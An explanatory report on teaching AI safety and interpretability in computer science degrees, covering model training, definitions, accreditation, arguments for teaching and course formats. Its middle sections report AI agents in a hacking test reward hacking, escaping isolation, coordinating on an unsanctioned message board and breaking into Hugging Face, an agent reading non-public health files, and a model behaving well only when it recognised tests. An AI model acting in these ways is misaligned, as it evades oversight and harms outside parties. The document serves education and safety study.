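# Teaching AI safety and interpretability in computer science curricula

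## AI safety, interpretability and how a computer science degree is put together

AI safety is the study of how AI systems cause unintended harm and how to prevent it. The field ranges from failures that happen today, such as a chatbot inventing a legal citation, to the possibility that people lose control of very capable systems. Interpretability is a set of methods for understanding how a model produces its outputs. Universities are starting to teach both to computer science students, either in whole courses or in a week or two of another course. Anyone who plans such teaching needs to know a little about how these models come to behave as they do and how departments make room for new material in a degree.

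### How a model learns

Suppose a bank wants software to identify which loan applicants will probably repay. A programmer could write the rules by hand. With machine learning, she instead collects data on past loans, including facts about each applicant and whether they repaid. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the search for weights that make the formula's predictions match the recorded outcomes.

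Here is one step of that search, with invented numbers. The model uses two facts about each applicant, income in tens of thousands of dollars and the number of missed payments, with starting weights of 0.5 and −0.5. An applicant who earns $30,000 and has missed two payments scores 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. A standard function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability of repayment, here 0.622. But this applicant defaulted, which the model had given a probability of 1 − 0.622 = 0.378. The loss measures how wrong the prediction was. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, here −ln(0.378), or about 0.97.

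Optimisation is the procedure that reduces the loss. For this loss, the slope for each weight is the prediction error times the input that weight multiplies, which gives 0.622 × 3 = 1.87 for income and 0.622 × 2 = 1.24 for missed payments. The training program subtracts a small fraction of each slope, say a tenth, from its weight, giving new weights of 0.313 and −0.624. The same applicant now scores −0.309, the predicted probability of repayment drops to 0.42, and the loss falls to 0.55. Training repeats this many times across thousands of loans. Things the bank cares about but the data and the loss leave out, such as hardship or discrimination law, have no influence on the weights.

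A person can read a model with two weights, but a neural network is harder to read because it puts layers of simple units, called neurons, between the input and the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers detect edges and whose deeper layers combine edges into faces. These features come from the optimisation, not from a programmer. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a particular input. Suppose one neuron in a larger loan model computes income minus twice the missed payments, and outputs zero if the result is negative. For the applicant above, 3 − 4 is negative, so the activation is 0. For someone with an income of $50,000 and one missed payment, it is 5 − 2 = 3. After training, the weights are the same for every applicant but the activations vary, and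 much interpretability research consists of studying those activations.

A large language model learns in the same way, but its task is to predict the next token in a text. Given text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Developers call this stage pre-training, and it takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

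A pre-trained model continues text rather than answering questions, so developers fine-tune it. They first train it on examples of good answers. Then they have people compare pairs of the model's own answers and mark the better one, and they train a second model to predict those judgements as a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) explains that this method is useful because, on complex language tasks, people find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. The score only approximates what people want, however, and several of the failures that safety courses cover start with differences between the two. A syllabus that stopped at pre-training would also miss much of the recent progress in models because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have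 come increasingly from this later training and from extra computing power at the time of use.

### What each field would ask about the loan model

A researcher in AI safety would want to know when the bank's model does harm that nobody intended, and how the bank could find out before its customers do. If all the training data came from years of full employment, then during a recession the model may approve loans to people who cannot repay them.

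Alignment is the narrower problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If the bank retrains the model to maximise the income from each loan, the model may come to favour applicants who will struggle to pay on time for years without defaulting, because late fees count as income. This would increase the income the bank measures, but it is probably not what the bank's managers intended.

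AI ethics is the study of the values, rights and social effects at stake in building and using AI. Even when a model is perfectly reliable, people still have to decide whether a machine should make a particular decision at all, whether it may use an applicant's postcode, and who is responsible for a wrong refusal.

The words interpretability and explainability are often used interchangeably, but the loan example shows how they differ. Explainability covers methods that give a person reasons for an output, often without examining the model's workings. The bank can rerun the small model above on an altered application. With one missed payment instead of two, the applicant's probability of repayment rises from 0.42 to 0.58. The bank can then tell the applicant that one fewer missed payment would have been enough to pass, which the applicant can use, perhaps to contest the record. Harding and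 Kirk-Giannini note that such explanations need not show a developer how to improve the model. Interpretability is the study of how the model gets from application to score. A researcher can do this for the small model by reading its two weights. A network requires mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that traces computations through a network's internal parts. For example, a researcher might look for a group of neurons whose activations track the applicant's neighbourhood, then change those activations and see whether the decision changes.

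Safety researchers also care about interpretability because most testing draws conclusions from a model's behaviour, and many of them doubt that behaviour alone can establish whether a model discriminates or whether a capable model is deceiving its testers.

### The disputed border between safety and ethics

Suppose the model rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than other applicants with the same repayment record. People disagree about whether this is an AI safety problem.

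On the broad usage, work on bias in the loan model is plainly AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the view that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, and bias is a harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also takes a broad view, covering malicious use, malfunctions (including ordinary unreliability) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. On the narrow usage, AI safety is about catastrophe and highly capable systems. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which sorts AI research into fields, adopts a narrow definition: work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. It uses this definition because it is the dominant one in the leading developers' safety frameworks. Under this definition, work on the loan model does not count as AI safety. Discrimination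 is classed as ethics, and robustness and explanation for narrow models belong to a separate reliability class.

The two usages can appear in the same text. Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that Wikipedia's article on AI safety defined the field in terms of accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then said it was particularly concerned with existential risk. They think the choice of definition matters because a discipline's boundaries influence what its researchers read and whom governments consult. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the complaint that attention to speculative disasters takes money and talent away from people whom AI systems are harming now. It sums up the difference as whether alignment is treated as a problem of control or of justice, and identifies the opacity of models as a shared concern.

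Even in its broad usage, "AI safety" does not cover all of ethics. Whether a bank should have this kind of power over applicants is a question of legitimacy, which reducing harm does not answer. The broad usage is also practical for a beginners' course, because students can train a loan model on a laptop and watch it fail, while loss of control is hard to demonstrate in a two-hour lab. However, "AI safety course" then covers very different syllabuses, so any count of such courses depends on the definition used.

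There is a smaller distinction between safety and security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reserves "safety" for unintended harm in settings without an attacker. Many courses don't make this distinction and teach attacks on models as part of safety.

### How a degree is built and who can change it

An American bachelor's degree usually takes 120 credits, and a typical course is worth three or four. Every student in a major takes the required core courses and picks electives from a list. Many courses also have prerequisites, which students must pass before enrolling. An ordinary AI course comes after data structures, in the third or fourth year. The mix of required courses and electives varies widely between majors. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66 AI majors and found an average of 18 credits of required AI courses and 10 of AI electives.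 The required AI courses ranged from 3 to 42 credits.

Whether AI safety is taught in core or elective courses determines which students learn about it. Students who choose an elective on AI safety mostly care about it already. Required courses reach everyone, but they have less room for new material. *The AI Policy Module* (Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review which found that computer science students generally have to take only a general computing ethics course, where their university offers one.

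The quickest change is to a course an instructor already teaches. Weichert and colleagues put two lectures on AI ethics and policy into a graduate machine learning course in autumn 2024, then expanded them to three lectures and an assignment for a graduate ethics course. An instructor can often make this kind of change between terms, without revising the degree. A new elective or prerequisite usually needs the department's approval. A change to the core curriculum tends to need a university committee's approval as well, and to wait for the next year's catalogue.

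The easiest addition larger than a single course is a concentration, a named group of courses within an existing degree. Muzny and colleagues suggest that this is why concentrations were the most common kind of AI programme they found (118 of 361). They estimate that a new degree can take one to two years to pass through a university's governance, and at a public university the state may then have to approve it. At Missouri University of Science and Technology, for example, the university system's board approved a bachelor's degree in AI in November 2026, but the state's coordinating board still had to agree before teaching could start in autumn 2027 (St. Louis Public Radio, *Missouri S&T will soon offer the state's first undergraduate degree*, 2026).

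ABET, the main American accreditor of computing programs, specifies required topics in its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) and leaves the design of courses to departments. A computer science degree needs at least 40 credits of computing, including algorithms, theory, programming languages and software development. AI is not a required topic, so a department can add AI safety or leave it out without endangering its accreditation, as long as it still covers the topics that are. The criteria also require 15 credits of mathematics and statistics. Discrete mathematics, probability and statistics must be included, but linear algebra does not have to be, so a teacher of interpretability cannot assume that students have the linear algebra they need to work with a network's activations.

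These rules change slowly, and some proposed changes fail. In February 2025, after reviewing public comments, the board of CSAB, ABET's lead society for computing, stopped a proposal to require substantial coverage of AI in every accredited computer science degree. Separate criteria for degrees with AI or machine learning in their titles have got further. CSAB took charge of that discipline in October 2024, a draft went out for comment a year later, and the accrediting commission approved a revised text in July 2026. CSAB then expected a final vote on 6 November 2026 and for the criteria to first take effect in autumn 2027, three years after the process began. CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026) adds evaluating AI solutions to the draft's requirement that graduates "design and implement" them.

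For all computing degrees, the same document proposes adding "the responsible use of artificial intelligence" to the item on tools and skills for computing practice. A final decision is due in autumn 2027, according to CSAB. A department could plausibly meet this requirement by teaching students to use AI assistants sensibly, without teaching them how models fail.

Model curricula change even more slowly, and nobody enforces them. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, works with other societies to issue guidelines for computer science degrees about every ten years. The latest is CS2023. The guidelines recommend core hours, which are class hours that every student should take. Muzny and colleagues found no documented case of a university applying the guidelines to its whole curriculum.

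### What a safety course trains students to do

Safety courses tend to have similar aims wherever they sit in the degree. In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) looked at a handful of university courses in the United States and Japan before designing their own. They describe safety competence as the ability to recognise failure modes, plan evaluations and argue for mitigations, and they treat AI ethics as separate but complementary.

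A failure mode is a recurring way a system goes wrong. A student who can recognise one might see that a loan model's training data covers only good economic years and predict that the model will have trouble in a recession.

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model does or can do. For the loan model, the student might set aside loans from the last downturn, decide in advance what rate of wrong approvals would be unacceptable, and compare results across groups of applicants. Students also learn that a good result may prove little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Courses differ on whether students also run the tests they plan. Tan and colleagues taught without programming labs and asked only for plans, while Stanford's and Berkeley's introductory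 courses include practical work.

Arguing for a mitigation means showing that it is proportionate to the risk. The bank could send every borderline application to a loan officer, but that costs money and brings back the officer's prejudices. It could retrain the model on older data, but those data may no longer describe today's borrowers. For Tan and colleagues' final project, students had to identify who could be harmed, set criteria for success and justify the mitigation they chose.

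## Arguments for and against teaching these subjects

Several of the usual arguments for teaching these subjects justify an elective but not a required unit, because required hours replace material that every student would otherwise have learned.

### Responsibility for failures that a test would find

One argument for teaching these subjects is based on engineers' ordinary duties. People who build a system are responsible for harm they could have found through reasonable testing. Many AI failures cause this kind of harm, and most graduates who have never learned to look for such failures won't look for them. If these claims are true, a university that teaches people to build AI systems should also teach them to test those systems.

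Ansaf Salleb-Aouissi, who teaches a course on ethical and responsible AI at Columbia University, came to a similar view partly through a medical project. Columbia's *Teaching Future Engineers to Question AI* describes the project's model, which predicted premature birth and preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Most of the patients were White and about a quarter were African American. The model did badly on the African American patients, and the team had to correct its outputs afterwards.

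Such a failure is easy to miss. Suppose a model is right about 690 of 750 White patients (92%) and 170 of 250 Black patients (68%). Its overall accuracy is 86% (860 of 1,000), which looks respectable. A developer who looks only at that total would miss the 24-point gap between the groups, which takes minutes to find by splitting the results.

One objection is that junior engineers rarely decide what a company tests or what it does with a bad result, so teaching them to feel responsible may just give the company someone to blame. The concern about blame is fair, but the skill is still worth teaching because a manager can't act on a failure that nobody noticed. A hospital or small bank that buys a model may also have no safety team to catch failures. Sonja Schmer-Galunder, who teaches AI ethics at the University of Florida, told Higher Ed Dive that she wants more awareness of the engineering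 habit of building something, releasing it and seeing what happens. She hopes her students will speak up.

A department can't tell in advance which of its graduates will deploy a model, so this argument supports a required unit. I know of no stronger argument for one.

However, the argument supports only a modest unit on testing a model on different groups of people and under changed conditions. It does not justify teaching interpretability to every student. It also holds only if the training changes what graduates do at work, and a student who can run a test in class may still skip it under a deadline.

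### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills, AI agents (models that act on their own, such as by running commands) got around the controls isolating them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the agents' attempt to cheat by finding the test's answers as a main cause. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board.

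Texas Public Radio's *New funding supports AI safety research and training at UT San Antonio* (2026) reports another case, in which the Australian government said that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files in a national healthcare database. People who want universities to teach AI safety argue that these incidents show that losing control of an AI system is now a practical engineering problem. That would justify a required unit only if ordinary graduates face problems of this kind and a class can teach the causes.

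Both claims are open to doubt. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, and few graduates will work with one. OpenAI did not lack experts. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security response in early July did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Another university course would not obviously have prevented these failures.

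However, OpenAI's findings do include a lesson worth teaching. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods the longer they worked. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured objective while failing at the intended task. Students who understand it can learn to decide, before giving an agent a task, what it should do if the task turns out to be impossible. This practice also applies to an agent repairing a web shop.

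A new programme at the University of Texas at San Antonio shows what teaching for ordinary graduates might look like. With $500,000 from the National Science Foundation, it will give students eight labs in which they attack and defend AI-generated code inside isolated containers. Students will mostly practise finding security holes in that code, although Texas Public Radio presents the programme as help against rogue agents. Far more of them will encounter insecure code than rogue agents. The incidents therefore support a required lesson on what access to give an agent and how to check its work. Containing and monitoring the most capable models belongs in an elective.

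### Delegating work to AI

David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, opens his course Neural Mechanics with a story about using a coding agent. In Bau Lab's *Prologue*, dated January 2026, he describes asking the agent to improve his web page that draws the Mandelbrot fractal. His 780 lines of code grew to over 18,500. He writes that the new page works beautifully, but that he understands perhaps a tenth of it. When the agent offered him two ways of building something, he couldn't tell which would be easier to maintain or which might contain a hidden bug.

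Bau argues from this more generally that people have to understand how each option works to choose well between them. AI increasingly offers options that its users don't understand, first in programming and then in medicine, law and finance. So people who delegate work to AI can't really direct it unless they find ways to understand what it does, and Bau thinks interpretability can provide some of them.

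People already choose between things they don't understand by relying on tests, reputation and experts. Programmers pick compilers without reading their source code, for example, and patients pick between treatments. Bau's example is also flawed, because what he didn't understand was the code. Reading and testing it might have told him which version would be easier to maintain, but examining the coding agent's neural network wouldn't have.

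A good answer to the point about compilers is that they have years of use behind them, unlike a program that an agent has just written. Tests help, but they cover only what the tester thought of. Bau's answer to the problem with his example is more of a hope that interpretability can draw out what a model has learned and put it into a form that people can learn too. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) calls this the most important kind of interpretability research and says that the field does not do enough of it.

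Nearly every graduate will delegate work to AI, so required courses should include practice in judging the results. The experts in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) generally thought that computer science teaching could shift from writing code from scratch towards evaluating, debugging and integrating code that AI generates. The hope that interpretability will restore people's understanding justifies an elective rather than a required course, because the methods it depends on are still being researched.

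### Jobs and research posts

Another argument for teaching these subjects is that employers and research groups need people with these skills. Higher Ed Dive cites a 2025 study that counted more than 100,000 job postings a year for people with expertise in AI ethics. According to the Los Angeles Times' *As computer science enrollments drop, artificial intelligence classes fill up* (2026), employers now ask new graduates in every field about their AI skills.

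Neither fact is strong evidence about AI safety. A company advertising for an AI ethicist may want someone to check that it follows the law, and an employer who asks about AI skills may just mean the ability to use a chatbot well. Thubron, in *Move over, computer science*, reports a more basic worry among some employers that graduates of AI programmes know advanced models but struggle with networking, basic security and production code.

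Research groups need people with much more training than a short unit can provide. Boaz Barak planned his autumn 2025 AI safety course at Harvard with a limited number of places, and in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* he tells applicants to reproduce a variant of a published experiment on misaligned models before the course starts. Demand for trained people is a good reason to offer electives like his but a poor reason to make any of this material compulsory, since employers want many skills that a degree leaves out.

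### Inspecting a model as a kind of debugging

One argument for teaching interpretability is that it extends debugging, which every computer science student learns, to neural networks. When an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, a programmer looks at the values inside it, because the same wrong answer can have several causes that need different repairs. Similarly, if a bank's loan model rejects a reliable applicant, it may be treating her postcode as a sign of risk or reading a blank field as zero income, and the output is the same in both cases.

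Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, similarly argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that understanding a network's mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is going on. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, has called for investigations of agent incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. But when OpenAI looked for the causes of the Hugging Face incident, it reviewed the agents' written reasoning, actions and outputs, which is closer to reading a log file than to examining a network's internal mechanisms.

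The comparison with debugging also has a weak point. Programmers decide what a program's variables mean, but researchers have to infer what a neuron's activation means, and they have sometimes been wrong.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability should get fewer resources. They review a decade of disappointing results. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that advanced models, whose weights fill terabytes, are too large to explain fully in terms a person can grasp. An explanation that is short enough has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

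Some leading interpretability researchers now accept part of this criticism. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and was disappointed by progress towards that goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a model's activations into separately meaningful features. It had predicted that probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) would work better on unfamiliar data if they used those features, but this turned out to be mostly false.

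*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a successful use of interpretability. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

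A few months earlier, Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who defends interpretability research, wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that he had no success story in safety to point to. He gives the example of GPT-4o's extreme flattery of its users. The model's behaviour revealed the problem, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and instructions, without any help from interpretability as far as is publicly known. But Potts also predicted that behavioural tests would eventually start to fail and that researchers would then need to look inside the models. The Sonnet 4.5 audit fits that prediction well, although it is a single case.

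Other researchers think the shift toward practical work could go too far. *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau's reply to the DeepMind team, defends curiosity-driven research with the example of Galileo, who pointed a telescope at Jupiter for no practical reason when Venetian glassmakers were already selling spectacles. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if interpretability has to compete with methods that need fewer resources and look only at behaviour, the work that survives will be whatever beats them, even if it produces no understanding. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) proposes judging explanations by what they enable people to do, without demanding immediate results from every study.

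Teachers don't have to settle every dispute about interpretability before teaching it. Hendrycks and Hiscott favor looking inside models by studying patterns across many neurons, an approach they say has made models more honest and harder to attack. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours that probes are simple and boring, and that they actually work. Several of the techniques with the best practical record are therefore among the easiest to teach, and spending an hour or two on them in a required machine learning course seems defensible.

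The case for teaching small models that a person can read is even easier to make. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that the law requires some decisions to be explainable. Bau's *Prologue* mentions Cynthia Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions should use only models people can fully understand. Tracing computations through a large network takes much longer and has a weaker practical record, so it belongs in an elective. Students there can read both sides, as in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*, which lists the essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* alongside the introductory readings.

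### Present harms and future superintelligence

One objection to some AI safety courses is that class time is limited and disaster scenarios are exciting, so covering them may draw attention away from people whom AI is already harming. This concern underlies a remark Salleb-Aouissi made in one of her summer classes, when the discussion turned to whether AI would become sentient or escape human control. "We don't need to worry about some future superintelligence to see AI causing harm," she told her students. She pointed to biased hiring software, discriminatory lending and facial recognition that fails for people with darker skin.

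This is sound advice about where to start, because beginners can measure bias in a loan model but not superintelligence. But the objection doesn't show that the degree should exclude future risks, and Salleb-Aouissi herself says that concerns about robustness and safety are growing as systems become more autonomous.

Barak's list of possible course topics includes privacy, mass surveillance and prompt injection (hidden text that a language model treats as an instruction), as well as catastrophic risks. He tells students that forecasts for AI range from utopia to catastrophe. He then has them ask whether each problem gets better or worse as AI systems grow, a question that applies equally well to bias and loss of control.

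The Hugging Face incident also made the division between present and speculative harms less clear. Agents acted against an outside company without anyone directing them to, a kind of harm that many people had regarded as speculative. Still, a department can justify a required unit without relying on forecasts. Tan and colleagues, who taught the safety course in Japan, call AI safety education a core competency because of present risks such as unreliable answers, bias and prompt injection. A department with only a few required hours can use them to teach failures that students can observe and leave most of the debate about superintelligence to an elective.

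### Laboratories in the classroom

AI companies know a great deal about these subjects, but they also have a stake in how people think about them. A company that pays for a course or sends speakers may steer students towards the risks it prefers to discuss and the methods it already uses. Students new to a subject find it hard to notice what a speaker has left out.

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a related complaint about research, arguing that attention to mechanistic interpretability should depend on its record, not on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers. The field does have close ties to industry. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as from Harvard, MIT and Northeastern. Potts wrote his defence of the field for a meeting that Anthropic helped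 to organise, and Tan and colleagues invited speakers from industry to their course. None of this shows that a company has changed what a course teaches, so for now the objection rests on incentives.

Keeping the companies out would have a drawback, because they hold much of the evidence. Even the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident depended on OpenAI's cooperation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that its three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. *Now's the Time* (2026), which argues for moving computer science towards systems engineering, suggests that people from industry may need to help shape the curriculum while universities keep their independence. An instructor could assign a company's account alongside an outside one and keep control of the reading list and the grading.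 These safeguards matter most in a required course, because students can't choose a different one.

### A full core and content that dates

The most practical objection is that the core curriculum is already full. Every hour of AI safety replaces an hour of something else, and algorithms or operating systems will probably be useful for longer. Employers' complaints that graduates lack fundamentals strengthen this objection.

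The objection that these subjects take class time from others is serious against a new required course but fairly weak against a three-hour unit. A three-credit course that meets for three hours a week over 14 weeks has 42 class hours, so three hours on testing models for failures would take up 7% of it. The 40 computing credits that ABET requires come to about 560 class hours at the same rate, and three hours would be about half of one per cent of that total.

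A department can also spread the material across courses. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) recommends placing "breadcrumbs", small exercises on topics such as ethics and responsible AI, in courses throughout the degree. The drawback is that no one is responsible for the material as a whole, so each instructor can drop a piece without anyone noticing.

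Another concern is that the content will soon be out of date. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* reports experts' view that an AI curriculum has to be flexible because the discipline keeps changing. For example, a course built around sparse autoencoders in 2024 would have needed rewriting by March 2025, when Google DeepMind's researchers announced that they were giving the method lower priority.

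The underlying concepts have lasted longer than the tools. In 2026, OpenAI explained reward hacking with an example from a decade earlier, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race. Concepts like this are the safest choice for required course hours. The latest tools fit better in an elective, which its instructor can revise every year.

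## Choosing the format of the course and running it

A department that wants to teach AI safety or interpretability can choose from three formats. An embedded module takes up one or a few classes of an existing course. A separate course has its own credits, staff and enrolment. A thread is a set of short pieces in several courses, planned together so that students meet the subject repeatedly.

| | Embedded module | Separate course | Thread |
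|---|---|---|---|
| Class hours | 1 to 3 | About 24 to 36 | 15 minutes to an hour in each course |
| Prerequisites | Those of the host course | Often machine learning, probability and Python | Those of each host course |
| Staff | The host instructor, sometimes with a visiting specialist | An instructor who knows the field, and assistants if students do projects | A coordinator and every host instructor |
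| Students reached | Everyone in the host course | A few dozen volunteers | Every student in the major, if the host courses are required |
| Usual way of failing | Students treat it as a break from the real course | It attracts people who already care about the subject | Pieces overlap or disappear |

The hours for separate courses come from two recent examples. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) scheduled about 18 classes of 80 minutes, or about 24 hours. Harvard's AI safety seminar had 13 classes of 2 hours 45 minutes, or about 36 hours.

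### What Harvard learned from embedding ethics

The best-documented attempt to embed a subject in existing computer science courses is Harvard's Embedded EthiCS, which teaches ethics. The computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons founded the programme in 2017, and it sends philosophers into computer science courses to teach a class or two. The team's article on the pilot, also called *Embedded EthiCS*, explains that even students who cared about ethics lost sight of it once they had a technical problem to solve. The founders hoped that repeated practice during technical work would make ethical reasoning a habit. Simmons told Harvard's engineering school that a separate course can give students the impression that ethics comes after the "real" computer science.

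In the module for the introductory machine learning course, for example, a philosopher explained several theories of wrongful discrimination, then described an employer whose hiring procedure had a sound business reason but produced results that correlated with applicants' race. Students debated whether this was discrimination and discussed a mathematical result about conflicts between definitions of fairness. For homework, they designed a fairer hiring algorithm and defended their choices.

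Hosting a module typically took the computer science instructor only three hours, while the philosopher spent far longer on it. According to the team's article, a teaching assistant working 14 to 20 hours a week could prepare and teach three or four modules in a term. Over a 14-week term, that is 196 to 280 hours, or roughly 50 to 90 hours per module. A computer scientist who already knows how models fail might need less time, but a lecturer new to the subject should plan on more than three hours.

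Embedding can also go wrong in the classroom. In *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, Lattman describes a module in a programming course that about 50 of the nearly 200 students attended. It took place two days after the midterm, and attendance was expected but not compulsory. The speaker spent the first 20 minutes on the meaning of "responsibility". Students then had to write 400 words on what an engineer should do about a design choice that would foreseeably cause harm. Lattman answered that the engineer should not make that choice, and came away without any tools for foreseeing the harm. Another student complained that the machine learning module had little to do with the course.

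Other students enjoyed the modules, and in the pilot's surveys more than 80% of respondents in every course found the classes interesting. But a survey handed out after a class like the one Lattman attended would probably miss the three-quarters of students who did not attend. Salil Vadhan, a Harvard computer scientist, gave a better sign when he told Lattman he thought that most students in his own course welcomed the module. They had a homework problem in which they expressed ideas of fairness mathematically.

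A safety module can avoid obvious answers by having students find something out. For example, they can't tell how well a medical model works for each group of patients until they split its results by group. The Harvard team also recommends that the assignment count towards the grade and that the regular instructor attend, because students notice both.

The Harvard Crimson reported that Embedded EthiCS had expanded from four courses in spring 2017 to a dozen in one semester. By late 2025 it had helped Stanford, the University of Toronto, the Technion and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln start similar programmes, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). It had also helped nine members of an alliance of Hispanic-serving institutions pilot ethics teaching focused on AI. Matthew Kopec, who directs Embedded EthiCS, recommends modules partly because a university can introduce them without waiting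 for a new post or course approval.

Embedded EthiCS still relies on temporary staff. In 2023, when one faculty member and a group of postdoctoral fellows did the teaching, Kopec told The Harvard Crimson (2023) that permanent posts in computer science and philosophy would solve many problems. Harvard University's *Embedded EthiCS Postdoctoral Fellowship in Philosophy* offered three places from July 2025, for at most three years and subject to funding. Fellows were to spend half their time on the programme. A department that copies the model needs a plan for staffing the course after the fellows leave.

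### Turning modules into a thread

Embedded EthiCS is a thread made of modules. In *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, Dougherty (2026) found modules in courses from every major area of the undergraduate degree except the theory of computation. Stanford has a similar programme in its core courses. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Application Process for Embedded Ethics Fellowship* announced three or four fellowships for 2026–27. The fellows are to spend half their time on the programme, equivalent to one and a half to two full-time people.

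Most departments don't have the resources for that, but a thread can use much smaller pieces. Dougherty proposes spending 15 minutes on what Rice's theorem means in practice after proving it in class. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The instructor can then ask which companies promise something the theorem rules out, such as a tool that verifies the alignment of any AI system. Students also need to know that the theorem still allows proofs about a particular program.

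Some material can be taught through assignments, without taking class time. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) mentions an algorithms assignment in which students look for the safest path instead of the shortest. Dougherty suggests adding a written comment to a standard exercise on reductions, where students transform one problem into another. In the comment, students describe a hypothetical real-world system that would rely on the transformation and identify one thing the transformation leaves out. For example, a bank that reduces "should we lend to this person?" to "will this person repay?" leaves out hardship.

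Instructors can also spread short sessions across a single course. Harvard's introductory programming course, CS50, had short ethics sessions in weeks 0, 2, 5 and 7. A later session helped students think about the effects of their own final projects, according to Embedded EthiCS (2023).

Some evidence suggests that modules should be spread across semesters. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) summarises research from 2023 that compared one ethics module with several. Extra modules in the same semester did not increase students' reported confidence in dealing with ethical questions. Their confidence fell between semesters, but a module in a later semester brought it back to the original level. These are self-ratings, and the modules taught ethics, so the evidence for AI safety is indirect. Still, it gives a department with three hours available over three years a reason to teach one hour a year.

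A thread that runs through several courses is hard to coordinate. After the Embedded EthiCS pilot, one student complained that modules in two classes overlapped. Someone has to keep a list of which course teaches which idea and check it each term, especially when a course gets a new instructor. If no one does this, an embedded module is safer than a thread.

### How separate courses differ

The designers of a separate course have to decide what students must already know. Stanford (2024) planned the autumn edition of CS120 as a survey and offered an optional class to review machine learning. The 19 scheduled classes covered topics including human preferences, adversarial attacks, interpretability and the oversight of advanced AI, and guests taught six of the classes. Students had a weekly quiz on the lectures and the readings, which were mostly research papers. A third of the grade came from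 a project, which could be an experiment, a literature review or a policy recommendation, and a tenth came from reviewing other students' work.

This flexibility accommodates students with different backgrounds, but a student who chooses a literature review may get little practice testing a model. Weekly quizzes are a sensible choice for such a course because they make students keep up with the reading and are quick to mark.

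Singapore Management University's undergraduate course *AI Safety* (CS427) takes its structure from computer security. Students learn to attack AI systems, measure how vulnerable they are and reduce the risk. The attacks include adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong) and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). Students also try membership inference, an attack that aims to work out whether the training data included a particular person's record.

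Attacks make good assignments because students can see whether an attack worked. But a course organised around attacks may lead students to expect an attacker behind every failure. The Singapore course includes bias, which can arise without an attacker, and an instructor could also add the example of a model that fails during a recession.

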